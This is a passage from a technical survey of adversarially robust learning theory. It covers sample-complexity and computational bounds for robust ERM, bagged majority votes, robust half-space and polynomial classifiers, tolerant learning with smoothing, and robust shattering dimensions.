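For the bit strings of length 100, with d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the RERM bound rose to 2.6 million examples at radius 5. Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound stays at 100,000 for every radius, up to a constant factor. The contrast is more extreme for the single-point classifiers on the p-dimensional integer grid. The RERM guarantee gets worse as p grows, but in the realizable setting, on the order of (1 + log(1/δ))/ε examples suffice for the vote in every dimension.

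At r = 0, the new bounds match the ordinary lower bounds for nontrivial classes. So up to a constant factor, a VC class needs no more examples at any radius than at r = 0, and it may need fewer.

The theorem compares the hardest distribution at one radius with the hardest at another, so robustness may still take more data on a particular distribution. The theorem is therefore compatible with the large loss of robust accuracy on new images that Schmidt and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. Their network was also a single approximate minimiser rather than a vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether a vote of adversarially trained networks, each trained on a random half of the data, would do better on new images.

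## How much computation does a robust learner need?

Voting keeps the number of examples low but adds computation, because each voter comes from its own run of RERM. A learner's total computation is roughly the number of calls it makes to RERM multiplied by the computation per call. Exact binomial bagging makes 2ᵐ calls, which is infeasible even for m = 100.

### A random selection of voters

Suppose a share s of the classifiers in the full vote label a point z as 1. If we draw N of these classifiers at random, the share in the selection differs from s by more than 1/8 with probability at most 2e^(−N/32), by Hoeffding's inequality. So 170 classifiers are enough for 99% confidence at z. But the adversary can choose among infinitely many points in the ball, and a selection that is accurate at z may be far off at others.

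We can solve this problem by treating the classifiers as random examples and each point z as a function that maps a classifier h to h(z). These functions form a class whose VC dimension is the dual VC dimension d*, so ordinary uniform convergence applies. If N is of order d* + log(1/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the share in the selection is within 1/8 of the full share at every point simultaneously.

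If the full vote is nearly tied, a selection of voters that deviates slightly from it can give a different outcome. Montasser therefore proves that, for all but a share of order (d + log(1/δ))/m of test examples, more than 3/4 of the full vote is right at every point of the ball. A selection that is off by at most 1/8 then has more than 5/8 of its voters right. Requiring 3/4 instead of a bare majority changes only the constants.

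Montasser's algorithm makes on the order of d* + log(1/δ) calls to RERM. For each call, it picks a number t at random between m/4 and m − 1 and draws t examples with replacement from the first t in the sample. Hanneke and Shaeiri approximate the vote separately for each t, using on the order of d* + log(m/δ) calls per t, so they need at least m times as many calls in total, up to a constant factor.

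The 2019 learner runs RERM on every group of about d examples, which takes on the order of m^d calls. For half-spaces in nine dimensions, d = 10 and d* = 9. With m = 1,000, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten, while d* + ln(1/δ) is about 14 for 99% confidence. The calls in bagging are also independent, so they can run in parallel, whereas the 2019 learner's boosting step has to choose its classifiers one after another.

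In the agnostic setting, Montasser's learner makes on the order of d*·(log m + log(1/δ)) calls. To run fast, it also needs a quick way to compute the robust loss of a given classifier.

### Why fewer than d* calls can fail

For half-spaces and many other natural classes, d* is small enough for this to be practical in principle. For feed-forward networks with threshold units, it is at most polynomial in d. But d* can be exponential in d. For every d and every sample size m, Montasser constructed a family of such classes and proved that fewer than d* calls are not enough to learn all of them. If a learner makes at most d* − 1 calls, then for some class in the family and some realizable distribution, its robust risk exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3.

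The learner does not know which class in the family it faces. It can run RERM on data of its choice and inspect the returned classifiers at every point, but it has no other access to the class.

The classes have the structure of the previous section's example, with at most B = 2^d − 1 dissenters at each point. The label that all other classifiers give is the point's main label. The space consists of many blocks, and each block contains one point for every combination of a main label and a group of dissenters, in its own secret order. A test example arises in three steps:

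1. Choose a block and a label y at random.
2. Choose a random set A of classifiers. One classifier, the target, never belongs to A. Each of the others belongs to it with probability above 99.9%.
3. Let the adversary move the example to any point in the block that has main label y and whose dissenters all belong to A.

A classifier has robust loss 1 exactly when it belongs to A. The target therefore has zero robust risk, and every other classifier is wrong on almost every example. But the class is so large that many other classifiers stay out of A on all m training examples by chance. These have the same robust loss on the sample as the target, so RERM is very unlikely to return the target.

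When d = 1, we have B = 1 and d* = 3, and the learner can make two calls. Suppose they return the classifiers f and g. Every block contains a point u with main label 1, which only f labels 0, and a point v with main label 0, which only g labels 1.

| Classifier | Label of u | Label of v |
|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 0 |
| g | 1 | 1 |
| All others, including the target | 1 | 0 |

Both returned classifiers treat u and v alike, so in a block that the sample did not cover, the learner cannot distinguish them. The adversary can almost always move an example with label 1 to u and an example with label 0 to v. Whatever labels the learner gives the two points, it is wrong in two of the four equally likely combinations of order and label. Its expected robust risk is therefore close to 1/2, and Montasser's proof shows it is at least 0.49.

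A third classifier would label u and v differently and reveal the order. For general d, fewer than d* calls return at most 2B classifiers. We can make half of them dissent at u and the other half at v, and the same argument applies. With d* = 2B + 1 different classifiers, this split is impossible, and their majority is right everywhere because at most B classifiers dissent at any point.

The way RERM breaks ties might still reveal the secret order. Montasser rules this out by bounding how much information so few answers can carry. When there are enough unseen blocks, this is almost no information per block.

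The construction needs very large classes. For d = 1 and a single training example, the class has 9 million classifiers, and each further example multiplies this number by 3,000. The perturbation sets are abstract finite sets, but they become balls under the metric with distances 1 and 2 if each set contains the point being perturbed. One can arrange this by giving each original point two copies, one that every classifier labels 0 and one that every classifier labels 1, and using the copy that matches the example's label.

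In ordinary PAC learning, a majority vote of three minimisers is enough for the optimal rate, whatever d* is. In Montasser's class with d = 10, however, any 1,023 classifiers all misclassify some common point. This would matter little without an adversary, because a random test point is rarely one that so many classifiers get wrong, but an adversary can move the test point there.

### RERM for half-spaces is a convex programme

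A small number of calls helps only if each call is feasible. Without an adversary, each training example gives one constraint on the classifier, but a ball gives infinitely many. For half-spaces and norm balls, these reduce to a single constraint again, because the ball only shifts the threshold by r‖w‖*. Write the labels as yᵢ = +1 or −1. In the realizable setting, RERM has to find a weight vector w and an offset b with

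yᵢ(w·xᵢ − b) − r‖w‖* ≥ 1 for every training example i.

The 1 on the right only fixes the scale, since multiplying w and b by a positive number does not change the classifier. The left-hand side is a linear function minus a convex one, so the solutions form a convex set, and standard methods find a solution in polynomial time. For the max norm, ‖w‖* is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Splitting each weight into a positive and a negative part turns the problem into a linear programme with 2p + 1 variables, or 6,145 for CIFAR-10 images.

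Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, extended this to much more general perturbation sets. Their method alternates between an attack and a correction:

1. Propose a half-space.
2. For each training example, look for a point in its perturbation set that the half-space mislabels.
3. If there is such a point z, add the linear constraint that the half-space must label z correctly, and propose a new one.

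The ellipsoid method, a classical algorithm for convex problems, keeps the number of rounds polynomial. Step 2 needs a separation routine, which either confirms that a point lies in the perturbation set or returns a flat boundary between the point and the set. The perturbation sets need not be convex, because a half-space that labels a whole set correctly also labels every point between the set's members correctly. We can therefore replace each set by its convex hull. Montasser and colleagues also proved that an approximate separation routine is necessary even to compute the robust loss of a half-space efficiently.

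For norm balls, half-spaces need only one RERM call and no vote, because their robust loss class has VC dimension p + 1.

### Half-spaces with noisy labels

If no half-space is robust on the whole sample, the convex programme has no solution, and RERM has to choose which examples to get wrong. How hard this is depends on the kind of noise.

The milder case is random noise, where each label flips independently with probability η < 1/2. Montasser and colleagues replace the robust loss with a convex function of the margin yᵢ(w·xᵢ), taking ‖w‖* ≤ 1 and no offset. The function falls steeply up to a margin of r, then falls with a slope about η/(1 − η) times as large. Far from the boundary, the effects of correct and flipped labels therefore nearly cancel, so the flipped labels do not pull the boundary towards them. Their main theorem is stated for radius r, but the proof shows only that if the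 target is robust at radius r, the learner's robust risk is at most η + ε at the slightly smaller radius (1 − ν)r, for any constant ν > 0.

In the agnostic setting, learning half-spaces is intractable even without an adversary. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) therefore relaxes the goal by measuring the learner's robust risk at the smaller radius (1 − ν)r and allowing it to be as high as (1 + c)·opt(r) + ε. Its algorithm builds a short list of examples. An online learner, which updates its half-space after each mistake, proposes a half-space based on the list, and the algorithm then adds a random example on which this half-space errs.

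If the proposal makes more than 1 + c times as many errors as the best half-space, the best half-space classifies the added example correctly with probability at least c/(1 + c). For c = 0.1 this is 1/11. The online learner makes at most M mistakes on such examples, so about M of them in a row are enough. The algorithm restarts until it gets such a run, which takes a number of attempts exponential in M.

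For Euclidean balls, M is of order 1/(ν²r²), and for max-norm balls it is of order (log p)/(ν²r²). With c = ν = 0.1 and data in the unit ball of the norm, the running times are

- 2^(O(1/r²)) · poly(p/ε) for Euclidean balls,
- p^(O(1/r²)) · poly(1/ε) for max-norm balls.

A larger radius reduces the computation needed, because the learner is compared with half-spaces that keep a wider margin. The bound is useless at the usual radius for CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, that radius is r = 16/255 and 1/r² is about 254, so the exponent on p = 3,072 is a multiple of 254.

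Proper learners cannot do much better if approximating 3SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. Under this assumption, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that, for some constant ν, no proper learner for max-norm balls that gets within a factor of 1.5 of opt(r) can reduce the exponent of p below the order of 1/r². *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019) had given nearly matching bounds for Euclidean balls but left open how much computation improper learners need.

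### Polynomial classifiers

Even in the realizable setting, RERM can be hard for classifiers that label x by the sign of a quadratic polynomial in its p coordinates. Without an adversary, learning is again a linear programme, because the polynomial's value at a given point is linear in its coefficients. With max-norm balls, the learner has to decide whether the polynomial changes sign within a ball, which is NP-hard.

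*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) gives an approximate attack. It replaces each coordinate of the perturbation with a vector of length at most r, which makes the maximisation convex, and then turns the vectors back into numbers by a random projection. Some coordinates then exceed r, but only by a factor of order √log p. The attack either finds an adversarial example within this larger radius or certifies that none exists within r.

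Using it as the attack step in a convex programme gives a polynomial-time learner that loses the same factor in the radius. If some quadratic classifier has zero robust risk at radius r, the learner outputs a quadratic classifier with robust risk at most ε at a radius of order r/√log p. For p = 3,072, √ln p is about 2.8.

Awasthi and colleagues proved that, under the standard assumption NP ≠ RP, a polynomial-time learner must lose some factor of this kind. At the full radius r, it is hard to find a quadratic classifier with any constant robust risk below 1/4. More data would not help, since quadratic classifiers have VC dimension of order p² and order p²/ε examples suffice at any radius. These results apply only to proper learners, so an efficient learner that outputs another kind of classifier may still exist.

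### Adversarial training as approximate RERM

Adversarial training alternates between attack and correction much like the method for half-spaces, but for neural networks neither step has a guarantee. The attack is usually a fixed number of gradient steps.

Reducing robust error on the training sample can even raise it on new data, which is called robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows this for a ResNet-18, a common image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with a 10-step attack. The network's robust test accuracy peaked right after the first reduction in the learning rate, then fell markedly as training continued. This fits the theory, in which low robust error on the sample guarantees little about a single minimiser's robust error on new data.

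The same work avoids robust overfitting with a variant in which the attacker and the trainer optimise different objectives. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) also reports only a minimal gap in robustness between the best and the final network of a training run.

The bounds for bagging are too loose to show whether a vote would reduce robust overfitting in present networks. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If d is close to the number of weights, d/m is about 200, and the bound on risk exceeds 1 and gives no information. The number of voters required by the theory would also be far too large, since a 10-step attack already makes training one network take about ten times as much computation. Experiments are needed to find out whether a handful of voters would help.

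No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested a majority vote of adversarially trained networks that each learn from a different random part of the data. In the closest experiment, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025, *Learning from Peers*) trained three networks together and averaged their predicted probabilities. Each network's training gives more weight to images on which the other two disagree. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, at a max-norm radius of about 8/255, the ensemble classified 51.75% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 47.71% for the best of six earlier ensemble methods. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 27.72% and 22.32%. The comparison includes no single adversarially trained network, so it does not show how much robustness comes from combining three.

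*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) did use bagging and boosting, but on decision-tree models that detect network intrusions. Attacks succeeded against the adversarially trained ensemble 3% of the time, compared with 25% for adversarially trained models without this step and 56% for undefended ones. Part of this gain probably comes from the choice of model, because the ensemble used only the type that had proved most robust on its own. The attacks were also designed against other models and then transferred, so they may have missed the points where the ensemble's vote is wrong.

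## What is gained by comparing with a slightly larger ball?

The optimal bounds hold for a vote of many classifiers, while adversarial training usually produces one network. In 2023, Ashtiani and colleagues introduced a slightly easier goal, learning with tolerance. For this goal, a single run of RERM followed by a simple smoothing step is enough.

The adversary still moves a test point by at most r, but the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best member of H does at the larger radius (1+γ)r. With probability at least 1 − δ, its output ĥ must satisfy

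R(ĥ, r) ≤ opt((1+γ)r) + ε.

The number γ > 0 is the tolerance, and γ = 0 would give the ordinary goal. "Realizable" now means that some member of H has zero robust risk at the larger radius.

One reason to compare with a slightly larger ball is that nobody knows exactly how far a point can move before its correct label changes. Someone who asks for robustness at radius 8/255 could just as well have chosen 8.8/255, which corresponds to γ = 0.1, so it makes little sense to demand a risk arbitrarily close to a target that was itself somewhat arbitrary. In 2025 Ashtiani and colleagues added a second reason, an imprecise adversary who picks a point in B(x, r) but hits a random point within γr of it.

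The easier benchmark can make the guarantee much weaker at radii just below a jump in opt. In the two-point threshold example, the threshold at 0 has zero robust risk at r = 0.95. With γ = 0.1, the larger radius is 1.045, where every classifier has robust risk at least 1/2. A tolerant learner may therefore output a threshold with robust risk 1/2 at r = 0.95.

The 2023 definition requires a single sample bound for all r. The bound may depend on γ, so it can depend on the two radii only through their ratio. This is natural because dividing all distances by r turns the radii into 1 and 1+γ without changing the VC dimension or the dimension of the space.

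### Perturb-and-smooth

The first tolerant learner from 2023 needs neither RERM nor a search for the worst point in a ball. It works in the realizable setting:

1. **Perturb.** Replace each training point xᵢ with a random point of the larger ball B(xᵢ, (1+γ)r), and keep the label yᵢ.
2. **Train.** Run an ordinary learner for H, such as ERM, on the perturbed sample. Call its output h.
3. **Smooth.** Give each point z the label that h gives to the majority of the small ball B(z, γr), measured by volume.

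This resembles a popular practical defence that trains on noisy images and takes a majority vote over noisy copies of each test image.

The guarantee rests on a comparison of volumes. Suppose h mislabels at most a fraction λ = (1/3)·(1 + 1/γ)^(−p) of the larger ball around x. Then the smoothed classifier labels every point of B(x, r) correctly:

1. Take any z in B(x, r). By the triangle inequality, every point within γr of z is within (1+γ)r of x, so the small ball around z lies inside the larger ball around x.
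2. In p-dimensional space with a norm, volume grows like the p-th power of the radius. The larger ball therefore has (1 + 1/γ)^p times the volume of the small one.
3. In the worst case, all the mislabelled points of the larger ball lie in this one small ball. Even then they fill at most (1 + 1/γ)^p · λ = 1/3 of it, so the majority label is correct.

The ordinary learner sees a realizable problem, because some member of H is right on all of the larger balls. Its risk on perturbed points is the average share of the larger ball that h mislabels. If this risk is at most λε, then by Markov's inequality the share exceeds λ for at most a fraction ε of test examples. So perturb-and-smooth needs on the order of

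(1 + 1/γ)^p · (d + log(1/δ))/ε

examples. For γ = 0.1 in ten Euclidean dimensions, the volume factor is 11¹⁰, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁰.

The limit of 1/3, rather than 1/2, makes the majority easy to estimate. If the program draws 83 random points within γr of the point it is classifying, their majority label is correct with 99% probability.

A small example shows that the exponential factor is not just an artefact of the proof. Let D put all its probability on one point x with label 0. Choose as many centres in B(x, r) as possible that are more than 2γr apart. There are at least (1/(2γ))^p of them, or about 9.8 million for γ = 0.1 and p = 10. Let H contain the classifier that labels everything 0 and, for each centre, one that gives label 1 only to the small ball around it. These small balls are disjoint, so d = 1.

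If there are fewer training examples than small balls, some small ball contains no perturbed point, and ERM may return the classifier that labels that ball 1. The majority label at the ball's centre is then 1, so smoothing does not remove the error and the robust risk is 1. RERM needs only one example here, since every non-constant classifier makes a robust error at x.

### Why the method needs tolerance

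At γ = 0 the small balls shrink to single points, so nothing is smoothed. Ashtiani and colleagues show the consequence with the two-point threshold example and open balls of radius 1, for which t = 0 is the only threshold with zero robust risk. (Their version has the labels the other way round.)

The perturbed points fall on both sides of 0 but, with probability 1, never exactly on it. Suppose the ordinary learner puts its threshold at the smallest perturbed point with label 1. With 1,000 examples, this point is typically around 0.004. The threshold is wrong on about 0.1% of perturbed points, but the adversary can always move the test point 1 to just below the threshold, so the robust risk is 1/2 for every sample size.

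With tolerance, the learner no longer has to find one exact threshold. At r = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, the larger balls are [−1.99, −0.01] and [0.01, 1.99], and any threshold in (−0.1, 0.1] is robust at r. The same learner succeeds once a perturbed point with label 1 lands in [0.01, 0.1]. It needs 201 examples to succeed with 99% confidence, whereas RERM needs eight.

### Spaces without a natural volume

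A general metric space has no natural volume, but a doubling measure can replace it. Such a measure assigns a size to each ball, and doubling the radius multiplies the size by at most a constant C. Every complete metric space with a finite doubling dimension has a doubling measure, and log C is at most proportional to the doubling dimension. For γ = 0.1, doubling the radius of the small ball around z five times gives a ball of radius 3.2r, which contains the larger ball around x, so the volume factor is at most C⁵. The bounds for perturb-and-smooth and for compression therefore hold with p as the doubling dimension, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

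Tolerance helps only if the dimension is limited in some way. In the earlier metric whose nonzero distances are all 1 or 2, the balls of radius 1 and 1+γ are identical for every γ below 1, so tolerant learning is the same as ordinary robust learning. The doubling dimension of this space grows with the number of points in a ball, so bounds that depend on the dimension get worse as the perturbation sets get larger.

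### From the volume factor to its logarithm

The second learner from 2023 combines smoothing with sample compression. The 2019 compression scheme needed the vote to be right at every point of every training ball, which could take about d* voters. With tolerance, the vote can be wrong on a fraction λ of each larger ball, because smoothing removes errors this small.

Boosting reduces the vote's average error exponentially fast, to at most e^(−T/18) after T rounds. If the average over the m larger balls is at most λ/m, no single ball can have an error above λ. This takes 18·ln(2m/λ) rounds, with a factor of 2 to spare, or about 670 rounds for m = 100,000, γ = 0.1 and p = 10. About d training examples determine each voter, up to logarithmic factors. The volume factor therefore enters the bound only through its logarithm, and the number of examples is of order

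(d·p·log(1 + 1/γ) + log(1/δ))/ε,

up to further logarithmic factors. The agnostic bound has ε² in place of ε. At the time, no bound without tolerance was polynomial in d for every class.

In 2025 Ashtiani and colleagues obtained nearly the same bound with a much simpler learner, RERM-and-smooth. It runs RERM once at the larger radius (1+γ)r and then smooths the output h over balls of radius γr, as in perturb-and-smooth.

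The proof places a third loss between the robust losses at the two radii. For each x, VC theory guarantees a finite set C(x) of points in the larger ball, of size about d/λ, with the following property. If a member of H gives some label to at least a fraction λ of the larger ball, it gives that label to at least one point of C(x). Now compare three statements about a classifier h in H and an example (x, y):

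- (a) The smoothed version of h errs somewhere in B(x, r).
- (b) h errs at some point of C(x).
- (c) h errs somewhere in B(x, (1+γ)r).

If (a) is true, h mislabels at least half of some small ball. That half makes up at least a 1.5λ fraction of the larger ball, so (b) is also true. (b) implies (c) because C(x) lies in the larger ball. In the realizable setting, RERM finds a classifier for which (c), and therefore (b), is false on every training example. Since C(x) is finite, the counting argument for balls with finitely many points applies, and the loss in (b) has a VC dimension of order at most d·log(d/λ). Uniform convergence then shows that (b), and hence (a), is rarely true for new examples. The learner never has to compute C(x), because only the proof uses it.

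In the agnostic setting, Ashtiani and colleagues give guarantees only for variants that minimise the error on a known finite set of points. But the plain version works there too, by a lemma that Raman and colleagues had already proved for any three losses ordered in this way. With high probability,

- the risk under (b) of RERM's output is at most ε/2 above its sample error under (b),
- this sample error is at most the output's sample error under (c), which is no higher than that of the best member of H,
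- the best member's sample error under (c) is at most ε/2 above opt((1+γ)r).

Together, these inequalities give the tolerant guarantee with on the order of 1/ε² examples.

One of the 2025 variants uses a grid that has a point within γr of every point in the space. It runs RERM with each larger ball replaced by the grid points inside it, then gives every point the label of its nearest grid point. If the final classifier errs at a point z in B(x, r), the grid point nearest to z is within (1+γ)r of x, so the classifier from RERM errs at that grid point too. In p dimensions, this variant needs on the order of d·p·(log(1 + 1/γ) + log p)/ε² examples in the agnostic setting, again leaving out δ and further logarithms.

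The table compares the bounds in the realizable setting, omitting δ, constants and further logarithmic factors. The last column is for d = p = 10, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.1.

| Learner | Training | Order of the bound | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturb-and-smooth | one run of an ordinary learner | (1 + 1/γ)^p · d/ε | 2.6 × 10¹³ |
| Tolerant compression | boosting with many runs of RERM | d·p·log(1 + 1/γ)/ε | 24,000 |
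| RERM-and-smooth | one run of RERM | d·(log d + p·log(1 + 1/γ))/ε | 26,000 |

The last two numbers are much smaller because the natural logarithm of 2.6 × 10¹⁰ is only about 24. Reducing γ to 0.01 raises the first number to about 10²³ but less than doubles the other two.

### When RERM needs no smoothing

Smoothing removes errors on regions that are too small for the finite set C(x) to detect. If no member of H has such small regions, RERM at a larger radius is a proper tolerant learner even without smoothing.

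Bhattacharjee and colleagues made this precise with regular classes. A class is α-regular if, for every classifier h in the class and every point z, h gives the label h(z) to every point of some closed ball of radius α containing z. If α = γr/2 and h errs at a point z in B(x, r), then h also errs on a whole ball of radius γr/2 containing z. This small ball lies inside the larger ball around x and contains a point of any fine enough grid. The loss on the grid points therefore lies between the robust losses at the two radii, as before, but without smoothing.

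Half-spaces are α-regular for every α, and discs are α-regular if their radius is at least α. More generally, a class is regular if every decision boundary is smooth enough that all points within some fixed distance of it have a unique nearest boundary point. The classes with private points are not regular, because an isolated point with a different label violates the condition.

Sharp corners also violate the condition. For example, a disc of radius α inside a right-angled corner cannot get closer to the tip than about 0.41α. The decision boundaries of neural networks with piecewise linear units generally have corners, so the theorem does not usually cover such networks.

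The learner of Bhattacharjee and colleagues enlarges the perturbation sets by a random distance, up to a limit g, and then runs RERM. The lowest sample error never falls as the sets grow and stays between 0 and 1, so it can't rise steeply at many distances. At a random distance, it is therefore unlikely to change much if the sets grow or shrink slightly. The lemma of Raman and colleagues lets RERM use the largest sets without a random distance. They apply it under a similar condition on the perturbations, which they verify for half-spaces when the larger radius is three times the smaller one.

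The result for regular classes holds for arbitrary perturbation sets of diameter at most D in Euclidean space, with on the order of

d·p·log(p·D/(ε·δ·g))/ε²

examples. For balls of radius r and g = γr, the ratio D/g is 2/γ, so again only the ratio of the radii counts. For classes that are not regular, the same learner works with d replaced by the largest VC dimension of the robust loss class over balls of any fixed radius.

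Bounded half-spaces are regular, so RERM learns them with any positive tolerance, even under the patchwork perturbation sets for which every proper learner fails without tolerance. However, this success is partly due to a much weaker benchmark. In the plane, with boundaries at distance at most 1 from the origin and g = 0.1, every half-plane in the class mislabels some point q of the circle. About 3% of the circle lies within 0.1 of q. If the pieces are equally long and m is large, this 3% belongs to about 3% of all groups of m examples.

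An example's enlarged set contains q if any of its pieces lies within 0.1 of q. The groups that avoid nine given examples make up less than 3% of all groups, so at most eight of the 3m examples have enlarged sets that miss q. So every half-plane in the class errs on at least 2m − 8 of the 2m examples that D uses. For m = 100, the best member's risk on the enlarged sets is at least 96%, so the tolerant guarantee requires almost nothing of the learner.

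### Proper learning can still fail

Tolerance does not make every class of finite VC dimension properly learnable. Ashtiani and colleagues proved that for every dimension, every radius r and every limit on γ, some class of VC dimension 1 has no proper tolerant learner for Euclidean balls, even in the realizable setting.

The class is a variant of the 2019 class with private points. In each ball where a classifier errs, it has a sequence of private points that converges to the centre x. On the real line, one classifier might use x + r/2, x + r/4, x + r/8, ... and another x + r/3, x + r/9, x + r/27, .... Using powers of a different prime number for each classifier keeps the sequences disjoint.

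A classifier that errs in the ball of radius r around a centre therefore also errs in every smaller ball around it. If the balls of radius (1+γ)r around the centres are disjoint, the classifier's robust loss on the centres is the same at every radius up to (1+γ)r. The learner then gains nothing from the easier benchmark, and the earlier argument about unseen centres applies unchanged.

Smoothing solves this problem. The private points have no volume, so smoothing turns every classifier in the class into the same constant classifier, which is robust at all the centres. RERM-and-smooth is improper only in its last step, smoothing, which is why it is called "almost proper".

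### What tolerance still offers after the 2026 bounds

Tolerance no longer reduces the number of examples. Since opt(r) is never higher than opt((1+γ)r), a learner that comes within ε of opt(r) also meets the tolerant goal. As Montasser points out, order d/ε examples are therefore enough in the realizable setting, whatever the values of p and γ. In the example from the table, this is 1,000 examples instead of 24,000. For CIFAR-10 images, with p = 3,072 and γ = 0.1, this removes a factor p·ln(1 + 1/γ) of about 7,400.

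RERM-and-smooth calls RERM once, while Montasser's vote needs on the order of d* + log(1/δ) calls. The single call does not contradict his proof that fewer than d* calls can fail, because that proof uses the metric with distances 1 and 2, where a tolerance below 1 does not help.

The output is also simpler. To classify a point, a program evaluates one classifier at, for instance, 83 nearby points instead of evaluating many classifiers. Smoothing does not change a half-space or a norm ball, because the majority label of a ball is the label of its centre, but a vote of half-spaces can have a boundary made of many flat pieces. Ashtiani and colleagues asked whether their techniques could remove the dependence on p at γ = 1. The 2026 votes remove it for every γ, but this does not show whether a single run of RERM with smoothing can.

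Perturb-and-smooth can help when RERM is hard to compute but ordinary learning is easy, as for quadratic classifiers with max-norm balls. It is feasible in three dimensions with γ = 0.1, where the volume factor is only 1,331, but not in high dimensions.

Other methods based on random sampling have a similar problem if the learner doesn't know the perturbation sets and can only draw random points from them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that such a learner may need on the order of (D/g)^p draws. In their example, which of two half-spaces is better depends on whether the perturbation sets contain an extra ball, and random draws rarely hit this ball because it is small compared with the rest of the set.

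In online learning, where an adversary chooses the examples one at a time, a similar comparison still makes a difference to what can be learned. Without it, an adversary can force any learner of thresholds on [0, 1] to make mistakes forever, although d = 1. Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy (2025), in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification*, compare the learner's ordinary mistakes with the robust errors of the best member of H at radius r. If N balls of radius r cover the space, their learner's expected number of mistakes over T rounds exceeds this benchmark by at most

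√(T·d·log(e·N/d)).

For thresholds with r = 0.01, 50 intervals cover [0, 1], so the excess over 10,000 rounds is at most about 220 mistakes. The dependence on N is unavoidable in general, because every metric space has a class for which the bound is tight.

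## Does a larger radius need more examples or fewer?

For a class of finite VC dimension d, order d/ε examples are enough at every radius r in the realizable setting. The number needed at a particular radius can be far lower, and it can fall, rise and fall again as r grows.

Take the class of all classifiers on the plane, and suppose the data lie in a disc of radius R. At r = 0 no number of examples is enough, because the labels of the training points carry no information about other points. At r ≥ R every ball contains the centre of the disc. A classifier that is robust on all the data must therefore give every example the label of the centre, so all labels are the same and one example reveals them. Montasser and colleagues described the extreme case in 2019, where every ball is the whole space. (In the agnostic setting the learner has to choose between the two constant classifiers, which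 takes on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² examples.)

A larger radius has two opposite effects on the number of examples needed. It leaves fewer distributions on which some member of H is robust, so the learner has fewer possibilities to tell apart. But it also gives the adversary more points to move to, and the learner must label all of them correctly.

### Shattering whole balls

At r = 0, the VC dimension measures how many labels a learner has to find out separately. The obvious extension to r > 0 replaces points with balls. H shatters the balls of radius r around x₁, …, xₖ if, for every choice of k labels, a single member of H gives the i-th label to every point of each ball B(xᵢ, r). Let b(r) be the largest number of balls of radius r that H can shatter.

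The number b(r) equals d at r = 0 and never increases with r, because a classifier that is constant on a ball is also constant on every smaller ball with the same centre. In the realizable setting, robust learning needs at least on the order of b(r)/ε examples, since the label of one ball gives no information about the labels of the others.

The class of all classifiers shatters any collection of disjoint balls. With R = 1 and r = 0.5, the disc has room for five centres more than 1 apart, so b(0.5) = 5. No number of examples is enough to give an error of 1%, although this value of b suggests that a few hundred would be.

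To see why, let z₁, z₂, … be distinct points on a horizontal line through the centre of the disc. Let aᵢ be the point at height r above zᵢ, and cᵢ the point at depth r below it. The balls around aᵢ and cᵢ each touch the line only at zᵢ, and the balls around aᵢ and cⱼ don't meet when i ≠ j. For each i, a coin flip decides whether D contains aᵢ with label 1 or cᵢ with label 0. Some classifier is robust on all of these examples. But a learner that hasn't seen the i-th example doesn't know the result of its coin flip, and the adversary can move the example to zᵢ in either case. Any number of such points fit on the line as long as r < R.

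The robust shattering dimension s(r), which Montasser and colleagues introduced in 2019, is the largest number of points that a class can put in this position. H robustly shatters z₁, …, zₖ if each zᵢ lies within r of two points aᵢ and cᵢ such that, for every choice of k labels, some member of H gives

- label 1 to the whole ball around aᵢ, for every i whose chosen label is 1,
- label 0 to the whole ball around cᵢ, for every i whose chosen label is 0.

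Shattering whole balls is the special case aᵢ = cᵢ = zᵢ, so b(r) ≤ s(r) ≤ d. The lower bound for learning follows in three steps, with k = s(r):

1. Choose the k labels by coin flips. D puts probability 1 − 8ε on the first example and divides the remaining 8ε equally among the other k − 1.
2. Suppose the learner has m = (k − 1)/(32ε) examples. On average only (k − 1)/4 of them are rare ones, so the learner usually misses at least half of the rare examples.
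3. The adversary moves each missed example to its zᵢ, where the learner's label is wrong with probability 1/2. The expected robust risk is then at least (1/2) · 8ε · (1/2) = 2ε.

So if s(r) is at least 2, every learner, proper or improper, needs at least on the order of (s(r) + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable setting. In the agnostic setting, ε² replaces ε.

### What the two dimensions leave open

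A finite b(r) does not make a class learnable, as the disc shows. Montasser and colleagues gave a stronger example, where b(r) = 0. In a version on the real line, all classifiers give label 0 to the points after 10i + 1 up to 10i + 3, for every whole number i. They can give either label to each point 10i + 1, and they all give label 1 everywhere else.

At r = 1, the balls around 10i and 10i + 2 touch at this boundary point. No ball is labelled entirely 1 by one classifier and entirely 0 by another, so b(1) = 0. But the class robustly shatters all the boundary points, so s(1) is infinite and the class is unlearnable. Just above r = 1, the stretches with label 0, which have length 2, are too short to contain a whole ball, so examples with label 0 can no longer reach a boundary point in the realizable setting. A learner that gives every boundary point label 1 is then always right and needs no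 data.

Learning is impossible if s(r) is infinite, but it is unknown whether a finite s(r) guarantees that learning is possible. Montasser and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that it doesn't. In *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (2024), Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner described the question as unresolved, but settled a related one in which the learner and the classifiers it outputs must be computer programs that always halt. They showed that such learning requires a computable version of the robust shattering dimension to be finite, but that its finiteness is not sufficient.

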